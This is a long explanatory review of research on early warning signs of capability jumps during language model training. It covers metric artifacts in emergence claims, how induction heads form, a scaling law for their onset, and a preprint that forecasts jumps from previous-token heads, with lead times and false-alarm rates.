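# Early warning signs of capability jumps inside AI training runs

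## What a useful warning would have to show

Developers train a large language model over weeks or months without choosing its abilities one by one. Many abilities improve gradually, but others stay near zero for a long stretch and then rise within a small part of the run. Researchers call this emergence, a phase change or a phase transition, and a plainer name is capability jump. An early warning sign would be a measurement, taken during training, that changes before the ability does. With reliable signs, a developer could slow down, run extra safety tests or tighten security before a model acquires a dangerous skill, instead of discovering the skill when the model passes a test for it.

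### What a training run produces

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, compares its probabilities with the actual next tokens, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Each adjustment, called a step, is meant to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in the batch. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one in a hundred gives 4.6.

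*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of the scale of a training run. It describes a model with 32 billion weights, part of an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, that was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens at 8 million tokens per step. That is a little under 700,000 steps, or about 15,000 a day. Pretraining and two short follow-up stages on specialised data together took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors.

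Post-training took another nine days. The model first imitated worked answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task (rollouts), a checking program or a second model scores them, and the weights shift to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This phase took roughly five of the nine days, and the team later continued its best run for another 21 days.

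The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at one moment, which developers can test as if it were a finished model. The interval between checkpoints varies. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the older OLMo 2, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps in continued pretraining and every 200 steps in reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement learning step used 48 tasks with 16 attempts each. Unless someone logged more during the run, outsiders cannot date an event more precisely than the interval between two checkpoints.

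### Jumps over time and jumps between sizes

A capability jump is a rise in measured ability that takes far fewer training steps than the flat stretch before it. For example, a rise over 1,000 steps counts as a jump if it follows 50,000 flat steps, but not if it follows only 2,000.

Much of the public argument about emergence concerns charts that compare models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives a typical example: on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. These are three finished models, not stages in the training of one. A jump over training time happens within a single run, so a developer could in principle observe it as it happens.

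Jumps that appear as models get larger are related to jumps within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of small open models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten runs per size that differed in their random starting weights. One task was to continue a sequence that had already occurred in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten runs at both 160 and 410 million weights did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. So if every run stops at the same step, a chart by size can show a skill missing in small models and present in large ones simply because the large ones learned it before training stopped. The step at which the skill appeared also varied between runs of the same size, so a developer cannot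 just read it off an earlier run.

### How a metric can produce a jump

A jump may come from the way a model is scored, so it makes sense to check the scoring before looking for a warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this case for charts that plot performance against model size, and the same algebra applies when the axis shows training steps.

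Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the test counts it as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p to the power L. Independence is not strictly true, as the three authors concede, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves. For a ten-token answer:

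| Per-token accuracy | Exact success | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Each row improves on the one above by the same amount, 1.5 tokens. The middle column stays nearly flat, then rises sharply. The first row would probably come out as zero on a test with a hundred questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested models of the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly, and larger test sets showed that even the small models' accuracy was above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice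 score that gives full credit if the right option is the most probable one and none otherwise. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image classifiers by counting a set of images as correct only when the network classified all of them correctly.

When a jump comes from the choice of metric, logging the per-token score gives early warning with little extra work, because that score is already climbing while exact success is still at 1%. The smoother curve does not make the jump harmless. A computer program with one wrong token often fails to run, so exact success is the measure that matters to someone who wants a working program.

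### What the metric argument leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, but they do not rule out that language models can have such abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that set off the debate, three text-generation tasks still showed jumps under metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE. This does little to settle whether the jumps are real, because simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that both metrics can change steeply in response to small changes in per-token error.

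A better objection is that a smooth metric may be smooth because it measures the wrong thing. Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappear by switching to the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives a counterexample with two models that ignore the question. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75, half as much, even though neither model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

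Baherwani and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on training runs. They tracked the probability of a single correct token, so the curve was not distorted by raising a probability to the power of L. The probability stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. A probability near zero can still grow tenfold without showing on an ordinary chart, but their second experiment partly answers this objection. They took attention patterns (how strongly parts of the model draw on each earlier token) from the checkpoint after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Inserting sixteen or fewer patterns restored most of the missing performance, so something inside the model had changed between the two checkpoints, however performance was scored. The skills were elementary, though, and every model had fewer than a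 billion weights.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that metric choice explains some reported jumps, while others show up in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. They leave open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. They also point to controlled experiments in which many components changed gradually and only their combined effect was sharp. Such cases would be well suited to monitoring, since the gradual changes can be measured.

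The opposite error, taking a smooth loss curve as proof that nothing jumped, is at least as easy to make. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and the loss on those tokens falls overnight from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.0004. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that such breakthroughs are frequent throughout training but that averaging the loss hides them.

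### Lead time

A precursor is a measurable change inside the model, or in part of its loss, that comes before the jump in behaviour. To turn a precursor into a warning, someone has to set a threshold at which it triggers an alarm. The lead time is the gap between the alarm and the jump, measured in training steps, tokens or days.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, sets out rules for scoring warnings. A jump occurs when the ability first crosses an absolute level that the researcher set beforehand. The level is not defined as half of the run's final maximum, because outliers distort that figure and nobody knows the maximum until the run is over. The forecasting rule can use the log only up to the current step and may raise one alarm. An alarm after the jump gets no credit, and a run that jumps without an alarm counts as a miss.

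Researchers often report only how well a signal ranks runs by when they jump, which is weaker evidence because it doesn't measure how much notice the signal gives. A nowcast, Howe's term for a rule that fires at the moment of the jump, would rank the runs perfectly but give no notice. Across Howe's 30 small models with the same settings, an internal precursor and a simple threshold on the training loss both had a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect ordering. But the precursor fired a median of 975 steps before the jump, while the loss threshold fired 50 steps before it. In at least one run, the threshold fired 25 steps after the jump.

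A warning has to come early enough for the software to save a checkpoint, the developer to test it, and somebody to decide what to do. At the average pace of Olmo 3's pretraining, 50 steps last about five minutes and 975 steps about an hour and a half. These times only give a rough sense of scale, because Howe's models had two layers and nothing suggests that a larger model would give the same lead in steps. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints after one stage of post-training. With an hour and a half of warning, the jump would come before such a round was finished, unless the developer had agreed to pause training as soon as the alarm went off and test afterwards.

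### False alarms

Pausing a run on an alarm alone is practical only if alarms are rarely wrong. Howe caps false alarms at 5% of the runs in which the capability never arrives, but a frontier developer would monitor many capabilities at once. Suppose 200 of them never arrive in a given run, and each monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate. That makes ten false alarms per run on average. If two real jumps also occur and the monitors catch both, ten of the twelve alarms are wrong, and the staff will soon learn to ignore them. To average one false alarm per run, each monitor would need a rate of 0.5%. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but they usually make alarms fire later, which leaves less warning time.

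Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs in which the capability never appears. A run that merely stopped too early is a poor test, because the capability might have appeared a little later and the alarm would have been right. Howe therefore builds blocked runs, in which the capability cannot form, by removing either whatever rewards it in the data or a part of the architecture that it needs. Howe reports no false alarms in 33 such runs for the final version of the rule. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 runs without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.5% would take about 600. That is feasible with tiny models. At the frontier, as Howe concedes, a laboratory has one run and no blocked ones, so it would have to take its thresholds from much smaller models and hope that they transfer.

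### Four questions for each case

The ten cases that follow differ in almost everything, from networks that learn modular arithmetic to commercial systems, and four questions make them comparable.

A useful warning would first have to show what jumped and on what measure, since a leap in exact-match accuracy may need no explanation beyond the table above. It would also have to show what moved beforehand, and how many steps or tokens before the jump, where the researchers give those figures.

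A useful warning would also have to work for someone who does not yet know the outcome. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it and apply that measure to checkpoints saved earlier in the run. A developer in the middle of a run has no finished mechanism to study, and may not know which capability to look for.

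Finally, the size of the models tested matters. Barez and colleagues found no published system that monitors a run, intervenes and checks the result at scale, so most of the experiments are several orders of magnitude smaller than a frontier run.

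## Induction heads: a jump visible in the loss curve

The best-documented jump in language models comes early in pretraining, when a model becomes much better at using earlier parts of the same text. In small models, researchers understand the mechanism down to the weights, which is rare. The jump is also large enough to show in the average loss, which hides most jumps. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, linked it to two parts of the model that work together and form at the same time as the jump.

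### A circuit of two heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer in turn reads these vectors and adds to them. A layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. At each position, a head computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of every token so far. It divides a total weight of 1 among those tokens, giving the most to those whose keys best match the query, and adds a weighted mix of information from their vectors to the current token's vector. Researchers say the head "attends to" the tokens that get the most weight.

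Suppose the text is A B C A, where each letter stands for a token. B is a sensible guess for the next token because it followed A earlier. Two attention heads in different layers can produce that guess. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, so it adds a record that A came before B to the vector at position 2. In the later layer, an induction head at position 4 computes a query from the second A. The query matches the record at position 2, so the head attends there and copies B to the output, which raises B's probability.

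The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in the training data. A standard transformer needs two layers to implement it, because the weight a head gives to position 2 depends only on the vectors at positions 2 and 4. B's vector contains nothing about the preceding token unless a head in an earlier layer has put it there.

To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of n tokens twice in a row. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of ordinary language is no help in predicting the second copy. The prefix-matching score of a head is the average weight it gives, during the second copy, to the token that should come next:

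prefix-matching score = (1/n) × the sum of a(i, i − n + 1) over positions i = n + 1 to 2n

Here a(i, j) is the weight the head gives to position j when the current token is at position i. A perfect induction head scores 1. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses n = 50, and a head that spread its weight evenly would then score about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues also require the head's output to make the attended token more probable, since a head could attend to the right position without copying the token there.

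A different score measures the behaviour of the whole model:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

Researchers average the score over many texts. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because there is more text to draw on, so the score is negative. A larger gap means the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens. The gaps below are written without the minus sign.

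### The jump in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, each trained once. The two main series of small models had one to six layers. One series had only attention heads, while the other also had the MLP layers of an ordinary transformer, which process each token's vector separately. Six larger models had from 13 million to 13 billion weights. The rest were small models trained on a different dataset or built with a modified design.

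In the models with more than one layer, the gap in loss between early and late tokens widened abruptly near the start of training. Olsson and colleagues put this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, although they give 1 to 3 billion for the small models. For the large models, this was perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training. Before the window, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower than at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Over 75% of the final gap formed during the window.

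The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose in the same window. The loss curve also developed a bump, where the loss fell more steeply than just before or after. According to Olsson and colleagues, this is the only part of training where the curve is not convex, meaning that the decline steadily slows everywhere else. Repeated words and phrases are common enough in ordinary text that using them better can noticeably lower the average loss.

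One-layer models had no bump. They formed no induction heads, and the gap between their loss on early and late tokens stayed small. The loss curves of the deeper small models first separated from the one-layer curve at the bump.

The losses on single tokens fit the same explanation. Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. The models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley" earlier in the passage. A head that copies whatever followed a token last time would produce both changes.

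After the jump, the gap stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in both a two-layer model and the one with 13 billion weights. Larger models still predict better at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens of a text. The score is therefore a good indicator of whether a model has passed the jump, but it is nearly useless for ranking models that have passed it.

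The bump appears while the ability is forming, which is too late to warn someone watching the run, so it is at best a nowcast in Howe's sense. It also doesn't identify the ability. A steeper loss curve shows that something widespread has changed, but Olsson and colleagues had to break the loss down by token to find out what.

### Which evidence is causal

Two things that appear together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form, and checked whether the jump moved. In a "smeared key" model, each head can mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

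new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The mixing supplies the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to provide, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change went through the jump, and two-layer models with it went through the jump earlier than ordinary two-layer models.

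The researchers also removed (ablated) heads from trained models one at a time. They set a head's output to zero while holding all attention patterns fixed, then measured the in-context learning score again. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. The results are harder to interpret for models with MLP layers, because those layers can combine the outputs of several heads, and removing one head may disturb a calculation that it doesn't really contribute to.

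Olsson and colleagues performed no ablations on their full-scale models, where a complete set would have been expensive. They grade their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

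Even the correlation is measured more coarsely in large models. The researchers saved the small models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. They saved the large ones only each time the number of steps doubled, at about 2.1 billion tokens and then, where the batch size stayed fixed, at 4.3 and 8.6 billion. Only one of those snapshots falls inside the 2.5-to-5-billion-token window. If the heads had formed half a billion tokens before the behaviour changed, which would be a useful lead time, these data would probably not show it.

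Olsson and colleagues also offer a rival explanation. During the window, a model may be learning a general ability to make heads in different layers work together. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that ability, and in a large model with many heads, the other results might matter more.

Later work supports some of this caution. In-context learning in Olsson's sense, a lower loss on later tokens, is not the same as few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt, *Which attention heads matter for in-context learning?*, which found that a different set of heads, called function vector heads, performs few-shot learning. An alarm tied to induction heads would therefore indicate better use of repeated text, but not necessarily the more consequential ability to learn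 new tasks from a prompt.

### Why the jump is sharp

Training changes the weights in small steps, so an abrupt change in behaviour needs an explanation. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) attributes the abrupt change to the way the parts of the induction circuit depend on each other.

In one experiment, researchers trained two-layer attention-only models on an artificial task. Each example showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and the model had to label a third image of the same character as one of the first two. The labels changed at random between examples, so memorising them didn't help. The models first learned to choose between the two labels shown, which gives 50% accuracy, and stayed there for a long time. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

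To see which parts of the circuit caused the delay, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced one part's output with an ideal version's output and let the model learn the rest. Supplying only the attention pattern of a previous-token head changed the jump little. Supplying everything the first layer contributes shortened the jump from about 200,000 training iterations to about 75,000. When the model had only copying left to learn, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve.

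From these and similar runs, they concluded that three subcircuits have to develop together:

- The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- The induction head matches its query to the right key.
- The induction head copies the attended label to the output.

Each is of little use without the others. Singh and colleagues illustrate how this affects training with a toy model in which performance depends on the product of three quantities, a, b and c. With single numbers in place of their vectors, and a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training then increases a at a rate of bc(1 − abc), and likewise for b and c with the letters swapped. If all three start at 0.1, each grows at a rate of about 0.01. When they reach 0.5, the rate is about 0.22, over twenty times as high. If b and c are already 1, a grows at a rate of 1 − a, which is fastest at the start, so there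 is no plateau.

Exact-match scores also depend on a product, but in their case only the score changes abruptly. In the toy model, learning itself speeds up because progress on each part strengthens the training signal for the others.

In the toy model, a warning could come from measuring a, b or c instead of their product. Each quantity starts at 0.1, takes about five units of time to double to 0.2, and reaches 0.5 about three units later. At the doubling, the product has risen only from 0.1% to 0.8% of its final value, which most tests would not detect. Someone who could measure a, b or c would already see a clear rise, about three units before the quantities reach 0.5.

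In a real model, researchers must first know which components to track. Singh and colleagues note that it is unclear how existing progress measures, which track selected internal quantities during training, could have uncovered their three subcircuits. Their own method worked only because they already knew the steps of the circuit and could supply ideal versions of them. Most earlier work had treated the copying step as easy and concentrated on matching, but copying could determine when the whole jump happened. Increasing the number of possible labels delayed copying and left matching almost unaffected, so a monitor on matching alone would have missed the cause of the delay. Increasing the number of image classes instead delayed matching, with little effect on copying.

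Ablation can also mislead a monitor by making an important head look unimportant. Several induction heads formed in these models, and their effects added up. The strongest one reached 98% accuracy on its own, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about 1%.

### Dating the jump before training

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether a developer could calculate the date of the jump from the training settings alone. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights, varying the batch size B (the number of sequences per step) and the context length C (the number of tokens per sequence). To these they added six finished Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights. Across the 35 models in the fit, they obtained:

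tokens at onset = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. Including model size did not improve the prediction, although all the models in the fit with more than 350 million weights came from Pythia and had the same batch size and context length. Doubling the batch size makes the jump come about 55% later in tokens but 23% earlier in steps, because each step covers twice as many tokens.

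The Pythia models used a batch size of B = 1024 and a context length of C = 2048. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000, B^0.63 is about 79 and C^0.38 is about 18, so their product is roughly 0.82 billion tokens. At 2.1 million tokens per step, that is around step 390 of 143,000. Outsiders can easily miss a jump this early. Aoyama and colleagues could not use the first OLMo models, for instance, because the earliest public checkpoint came after 4 billion tokens of training.

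Informal estimates put the jump in Pythia at roughly 1 to 2 billion tokens, between 1.2 and 2.4 times the predicted figure. Some of the gap probably comes from how people date a jump. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and date the jump to the end of the first segment, where the rise begins. Anyone who dates it to when the score is already high will get a later point.

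The law's estimate also depends on the measure used. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to accuracy in continuing a repeated random sequence, and their coefficients imply about 0.95 billion tokens for Pythia. Their coefficients for the average rank of the correct token among all candidates imply about 0.68 billion. Accuracy stays at zero until the correct token ranks first, so some of the internal score's apparent lead over behaviour is again an effect of the metric.

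A correlation of 0.986 is compatible with an error of this size because it measures only how closely the points follow a straight line. It would be just as high if every observed value were double the prediction. Reporting the exponents to two decimals also overstates their precision. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with different random starting weights and refitted the law to those runs. The resulting average coefficients would change the Pythia prediction to about 0.69 billion tokens.

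The small models of Olsson and colleagues are a harder test of the law because they were not used to fit it. They had a context length of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step, which implies a batch of about 128 sequences. For these settings the law predicts a jump at roughly 0.37 billion tokens, but the jump came at 1 to 3 billion, about three to eight times later. One possible reason is that the context was four times longer than any used in the fit. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts delay the jump by making the right earlier token harder to find, and that their law may not hold for such contexts. The delay may also come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change and which the law does not include. Olsson and colleagues raised it gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, whereas Aoyama and colleagues reached the full rate after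 about 10 million.

### Why the law gives no warning of an unknown jump

The formula can give a date for the jump before training starts, but it assumes that the jump will happen. Aoyama and colleagues trained a model with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 16. The formula predicts a jump at about 9 million tokens, but no induction head had formed after a billion. Over 95% of text passages that short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so the model had almost nothing from which to learn an induction head. The researchers reasonably left such runs out of the fit, but anyone using the formula as a forecast would have had a false alarm in this run, where the setup effectively blocked the jump.

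They then generated text with controlled amounts of repetition to study what data induction heads need to form. Two quantities mattered, the share of tokens that had already occurred in the passage and the chance that such a token was followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the earlier continuation recurred 30% of the time, but not if it recurred 20% of the time. A developer could measure both quantities in a dataset before training, but would only think to do so if they already knew that the ability in question was copying repeated pairs.

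The law also depends on hindsight. Each of its 35 data points is the date of a jump, read from a completed curve. The score on that curve exists because researchers had earlier analyzed two-layer models and found the circuit. For a skill that no model has yet shown, there are no dates to fit and no score to plot, and nothing suggests that the law's constants would carry over. Aoyama and Wilcox had previously found that batch size has a similar effect on the attention patterns that track grammar, but it is not known whether the rest of the law extends to other abilities.

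A developer could still use the law to prepare for the jump it describes, by saving checkpoints more often around the predicted step. Developers could also test new monitoring tools on this jump, because induction heads appear in practically every transformer with two or more layers trained on ordinary text. A tool that misses a jump with a known mechanism and roughly known timing is unlikely to catch one that nobody expects.

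## Forecasting the jump in a single run

The law based on batch size and context length predicts that the jump will come at the same point in every run with the same settings. Such runs still differ because each starts from different random weights, and a developer cares about the one in progress. Howe's preprint tests whether a measurement inside a run can forecast that run's jump. The capability is again induction, and the precursor is the previous-token head, which must form before an induction head can use it.

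### Thirty runs and a frozen rule

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. Howe also did 15 blocked runs to count false alarms. Software measured the attention heads at short intervals throughout each run, and the alarm went off when a previous-token head's score crossed a set threshold.

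Howe committed to each forecasting rule by recording it in a public code repository before scoring it on fresh runs. Without this step, a researcher can try many thresholds on finished runs and report the one that happened to work.

The alarm and a threshold on the training loss ranked the 30 runs equally well, but the alarm's median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of training, compared with 50 steps for the loss threshold. The threshold's lead was this short even though Howe used the most favourable version of the rule. The alarm probably came earlier because a previous-token head does little for the model's predictions in this language until an induction head reads from it. The loss barely changes when the previous-token head forms, and falls only once the whole circuit works.

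Howe also gave each forecast as an interval, using a method called conformal prediction. The method takes the errors that a rule made on earlier runs and uses their size as the margin for the next run. Howe then counted how often the jump fell inside the interval:

| Test | Jumps inside the interval |
|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, same settings | 15 of 15 |
| First new configuration, blind | 10 of 10 |
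| Second new configuration, blind | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate, blind, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 |

The intervals covered 39 of 40 jumps, but coverage is the least informative of these results. Any interval will cover the jump if it is wide enough. And if runs with the same settings all jump at about the same time, an interval around the average jump time of earlier runs would also cover most of them, without using any precursor. The spread between seeds exceeded the minimum Howe had required by only 0.01. The 975-step lead is better evidence that the previous-token head helps predict the jump.

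### When the precursor has another use

A previous-token head is a sign that induction is coming only if the model has no other use for one. Howe tested this with a second kind of artificial language, in which the next token depends on the last two tokens instead of the last one. A model needs a previous-token head to predict such text well, whether or not it learns induction. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs that Howe trained on this language.

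The trap took several attempts to build. An unlearnable language created no training pressure to form the induction head. When the language contained too much other structure, induction did not appear before the end of the run, even where nothing blocked it.

Howe fixed the alarm by making it go off only if the previous-token head has formed and, at the same evaluation, a behavioural test that gives partial credit shows some progress towards induction. The combined alarm produced no false alarms in either kind of language, and in the second kind it ranked the runs perfectly. Howe recommends using both signals because each one alone gives false alarms in some setting.

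The second language is arguably more realistic. In ordinary English, the best guess after "York" depends on whether the word before it was "New", so tracking the previous token helps a language model from early in training. The simple alarm would therefore be hard to trust in real pretraining. The combined alarm requires a behavioural test, and developers cannot write one for an ability that nobody has thought of.

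### Why the fixed offset failed

The first version of the forecast placed the jump at a fixed interval after the alarm, about 975 steps. It held up in the two new configurations, and Howe then tried to identify one setting that controlled the gap between the alarm and the jump. Halving the learning rate multiplied the gap by 2.27 and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35, so Howe could not single out one setting from these results.

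A pattern appeared only when Howe compared the gap with the time the whole process took. Across 80 runs, covering both languages and a threefold range of jump times, the median alarm came 84.3% of the way to the jump:

alarm step ≈ 0.843 × jump step, so jump step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

In half of the runs the fraction lay between 0.825 and 0.865, and the extremes were 0.739 and 0.898.

The two rules can give different forecasts when the learning rate changes. In the original setting, a gap of 975 steps at this fraction puts the alarm near step 5,200 and the jump near step 6,200. If halving the learning rate delays both by the same factor, the alarm comes near step 11,900 and the jump near step 14,100. The fixed rule would forecast the jump at step 12,900, about 1,200 steps too early. The fixed rule passed its first two blind tests because neither new configuration changed the overall pace of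 training much.

Howe found the proportion after the fact, so it needed a separate test. The frozen version forecast that the jump would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, nearly the full range seen in the 80 runs. In five new runs at an untried learning rate, the ratio was between 1.160 and 1.226, close to the predicted 1.19, though five runs is a small sample. New blocked runs produced no false alarms.

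If the rule held for a jump on day 60 of a frontier run, the alarm would come around day 51, leaving nine days, ample time to test checkpoints and make a decision. But the developer would know only the date of the alarm, and the interval for the jump would run from about day 56 to day 69. A developer who wanted to act before the earliest likely date would have five or six days.

The same rule gives almost no notice of a jump that comes early in training, as induction does. Olsson and colleagues saw induction emerge between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At the average pace of Olmo 3's pretraining, about 120 billion tokens a day, that would be half an hour to an hour into the run, and sixteen percent of that time is five to ten minutes.

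Nobody knows why the fraction is about 0.84. Howe hypothesizes that different things the model could learn compete for the same weight updates, so other learnable structure delays the head and the capability together. Until someone tests that, there is little reason to expect the same fraction for another ability or a very different architecture. Howe also derived the rule by varying settings between runs, whereas frontier developers usually lower the learning rate during a run. Lowering it between the alarm and the jump would presumably lengthen the gap in a way the formula does not account for.

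### What public checkpoints can show

Howe also measured public models with up to a billion weights, from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families, and reports that the precursor came first in all three. The clearest case is OLMo 2, which had formed a previous-token head after a billion tokens of training but still lacked induction.

The results for Pythia were less tidy, and two of Howe's predictions failed. The precursor formed earlier than predicted, which helps monitoring, but the loss was also a stronger rival signal than predicted. The 70-million-weight Pythia later lost much of its induction ability, so even a correct forecast of when the ability will appear may not describe what the finished model can do.

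*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) provides independent support for this order of events. It followed the attention heads of two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million weights, through 22 checkpoints each. In both models, the main previous-token head's score rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction followed within the same window.

However, these checkpoints are too far apart to test the proportional rule. Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. If an alarm went off at step 600, the rule would place the jump near step 714, inside the same gap. Baherwani and colleagues had the same problem with their repetition task. In the example they plot, a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern were both missing at one checkpoint and present at the next, so the plot doesn't show which appeared first.

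Other model families provide even less evidence. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares three models with about a billion active weights each. OLMoE, the sparse member of the OLMo family, already had induction heads at its first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens. For a 1-billion-weight OLMo, Xu dates induction to 23 billion tokens, while Aoyama and colleagues thought the jump in the first OLMo models had probably happened before 4 billion. Much of the difference may come from definitions, because Xu uses a demanding threshold and counts a head only if it gives the right token more than 50 times the weight of a baseline. A precursor can appear to lead by billions of tokens, or not at all, depending on the threshold at which each signal counts as formed.

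Xu also reports a possible precursor inside the induction heads, the participation ratio, which reflects how many independent directions a head's output uses. In every induction head sampled, the ratio was already raised at or before the checkpoint where the head crossed Xu's threshold. This is weak evidence that the ratio rises first, because it includes ties. It also relies on hindsight, because Xu picked the heads from the finished models. When Xu screened every checkpoint from scratch, the heads doing induction when the circuit formed and those doing it at the end overlapped by only about a third, because some early heads had faded and new ones had taken over. A live monitor would have to scan all heads, since the ones that matter during the jump may not be the ones found in the finished model.

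When checkpoints are too sparse, researchers can retrain a small model and save it more often. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a Pythia model with 14 million weights that was saved every 100 steps for the first 20,000. The researchers measured how the model's losses on different tokens varied together when they changed the weights slightly. For induction patterns, this measure rose together with the induction score, so it would have detected the jump as it happened but given no advance warning. Even 100-step spacing is coarse for Howe's rule, which would give about 125 steps of warning, or roughly one checkpoint, if the jump came at step 800.

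### Looking for an earlier sign

The previous-token head also forms abruptly, so a sign that appeared before it would give an earlier warning. Li looked for such a sign in the weights. Many current models, including Pythia, encode position by rotating parts of the query and key vectors through an angle that depends on the token's position. In fully trained models of this kind, the strongest previous-token heads rely on that rotation in a recognisable pattern that can be read from the weights alone.

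The pattern did not predict the head's formation. At step 512, when the head was already partly working, it ranked in the third or fourth percentile of heads in its model on this measure. By step 1,000 it was in the top tenth. Li had preregistered the question and reports a negative result. A feature that reliably identifies a head in a finished model may be useless for spotting that head before it forms, and studying only finished models would not reveal this.

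### How much weight the study bears

Howe is the sole author and ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card. Howe also wrote an earlier preprint on the same general subject alone, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026). No other group appears to have repeated the forecasting test or published a detailed criticism of it. The work by Li and Xu is relevant to when the heads form, but neither scores alarms.

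Howe preregistered the plan in a public repository, not with a third party. The public entries make it harder to change a rule unnoticed, but they cannot rule out unrecorded trial runs. There are also small signs of haste, such as the abstract giving the number of public model suites as seven when the list of data has five.

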